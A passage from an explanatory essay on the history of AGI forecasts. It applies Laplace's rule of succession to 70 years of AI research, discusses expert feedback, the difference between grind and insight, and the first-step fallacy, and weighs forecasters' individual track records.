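| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

Between 2016 and 2022 the forecast date barely changed, so the wait fell by about a year each year, as it should if a forecast is steady. After that, the date also moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues report the same movement in prediction markets and in models based on computing power, and think this agreement between methods makes it more significant. But the people behind all of these forecasts have watched the same AI systems improve, just as the optimists of the 1960s had all seen the same impressive programs, so the methods are less independent than they look.

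The record shows that people who make public predictions about AI have often chosen dates about twenty years ahead, and that all such dates that fell before 2012 were wrong. It doesn't show that the field as a whole has postponed AGI by a year every year, as the saying implies.

### What past failures can say about today's forecasts

One can ask what the record alone would suggest to someone who knew nothing else about AI. Researchers have worked on the problem since 1956, which makes 70 years without success. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for events that haven't happened yet, gives:

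chance in the next m years = m ÷ (n + m + 1)

Here n is the number of years without success. With n = 70, the chance of success is 12% in the next ten years (10 ÷ 81) and 22% in the next twenty. The rule is crude because it would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year in 1956, and it ignores everything people have learned since. But it shows roughly how much scepticism a history of failure can justify. Seventy years of disappointment are a reason to start with a low probability for the next decade, though not one close to zero. A forecaster who gives a much higher figure needs evidence about AI itself.

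Whether today's forecasters have such evidence depends partly on their methods. According to Armstrong and Sotala, experts tend to judge well when the task is repeated, when it can be broken into parts, and above all when they soon find out whether they were right. The forecasters of the 1960s had almost none of these advantages. They were guessing about a machine that nobody knew how to build, and most of them got no feedback for decades.

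Current forecasters are in a better position on short-range questions, because they can predict next year's test results or how much faster AI will make programmers, and find out within months how wrong they were. The grades for *AI 2027* are feedback of this kind. But nobody has had any feedback on the last step, from AI that does well on these measures to AGI, and forecasters in 2026 have as little experience with that step as Simon had. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to learn from older forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead, and found that many were too vague to judge.

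Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish between "grind", which means a lot of work and money, and "insight", which means new ideas. People are fairly good at predicting how long grind will take because they have similar projects to compare it with. Nobody can say when an insight will come. In the 1990s and earlier, some forecasters worked out when computers would match the brain's processing power and assumed that AI would follow. They had predicted the grind but took for granted that no insight was missing. Forecasts that extend METR's trend use a better measure, because they start from tasks that AI has completed instead of hardware speed, but they also assume that no insight is missing.

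Many early optimists also made a more specific mistake that readers can look for in today's forecasts. They believed that a program that mastered chess would have captured the essence of human thought. A 1982 *Fortune* article called the general pattern the "first-step fallacy", in which people see a simple program work and suppose that a practical thinking machine will follow. Hinton made a similar mistake in his advice about radiologists if he assumed that reading scans was the whole job. Readers can ask a forecaster who argues from test scores in 2026 how those tests differ from chess. One possible answer is that the same systems now write software, solve mathematical problems and answer questions in most subjects, whereas Deep Blue could only play chess. Naam's objection that the tests are tidier than real research is a version of the old complaint about first steps, and more data on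 real research tasks could settle it.

Sceptics can also judge forecasters by their individual records. Musk's record is a reason to discount the next date he gives. Simon expected a computer to be chess champion by 1967, and after that year people should have discounted his predictions too. But these records give little reason to discount a date from someone who had no part in those predictions and uses other methods.

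Some people have drawn the opposite lesson from the record. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (Matthews), a journalist recalls thinking that several young people he knew were making a bad bet by devoting their careers to AI. They became leading figures in the field, and he now wonders what he should learn from having misjudged them. His examples have the same weakness as the sceptics' stories, because he chose people whose bet had paid off. Their bet was also that AI would matter enormously, not that AGI would arrive by a particular date. Someone could have won that bet in 2015 while expecting AGI in 2020 or in 2070.
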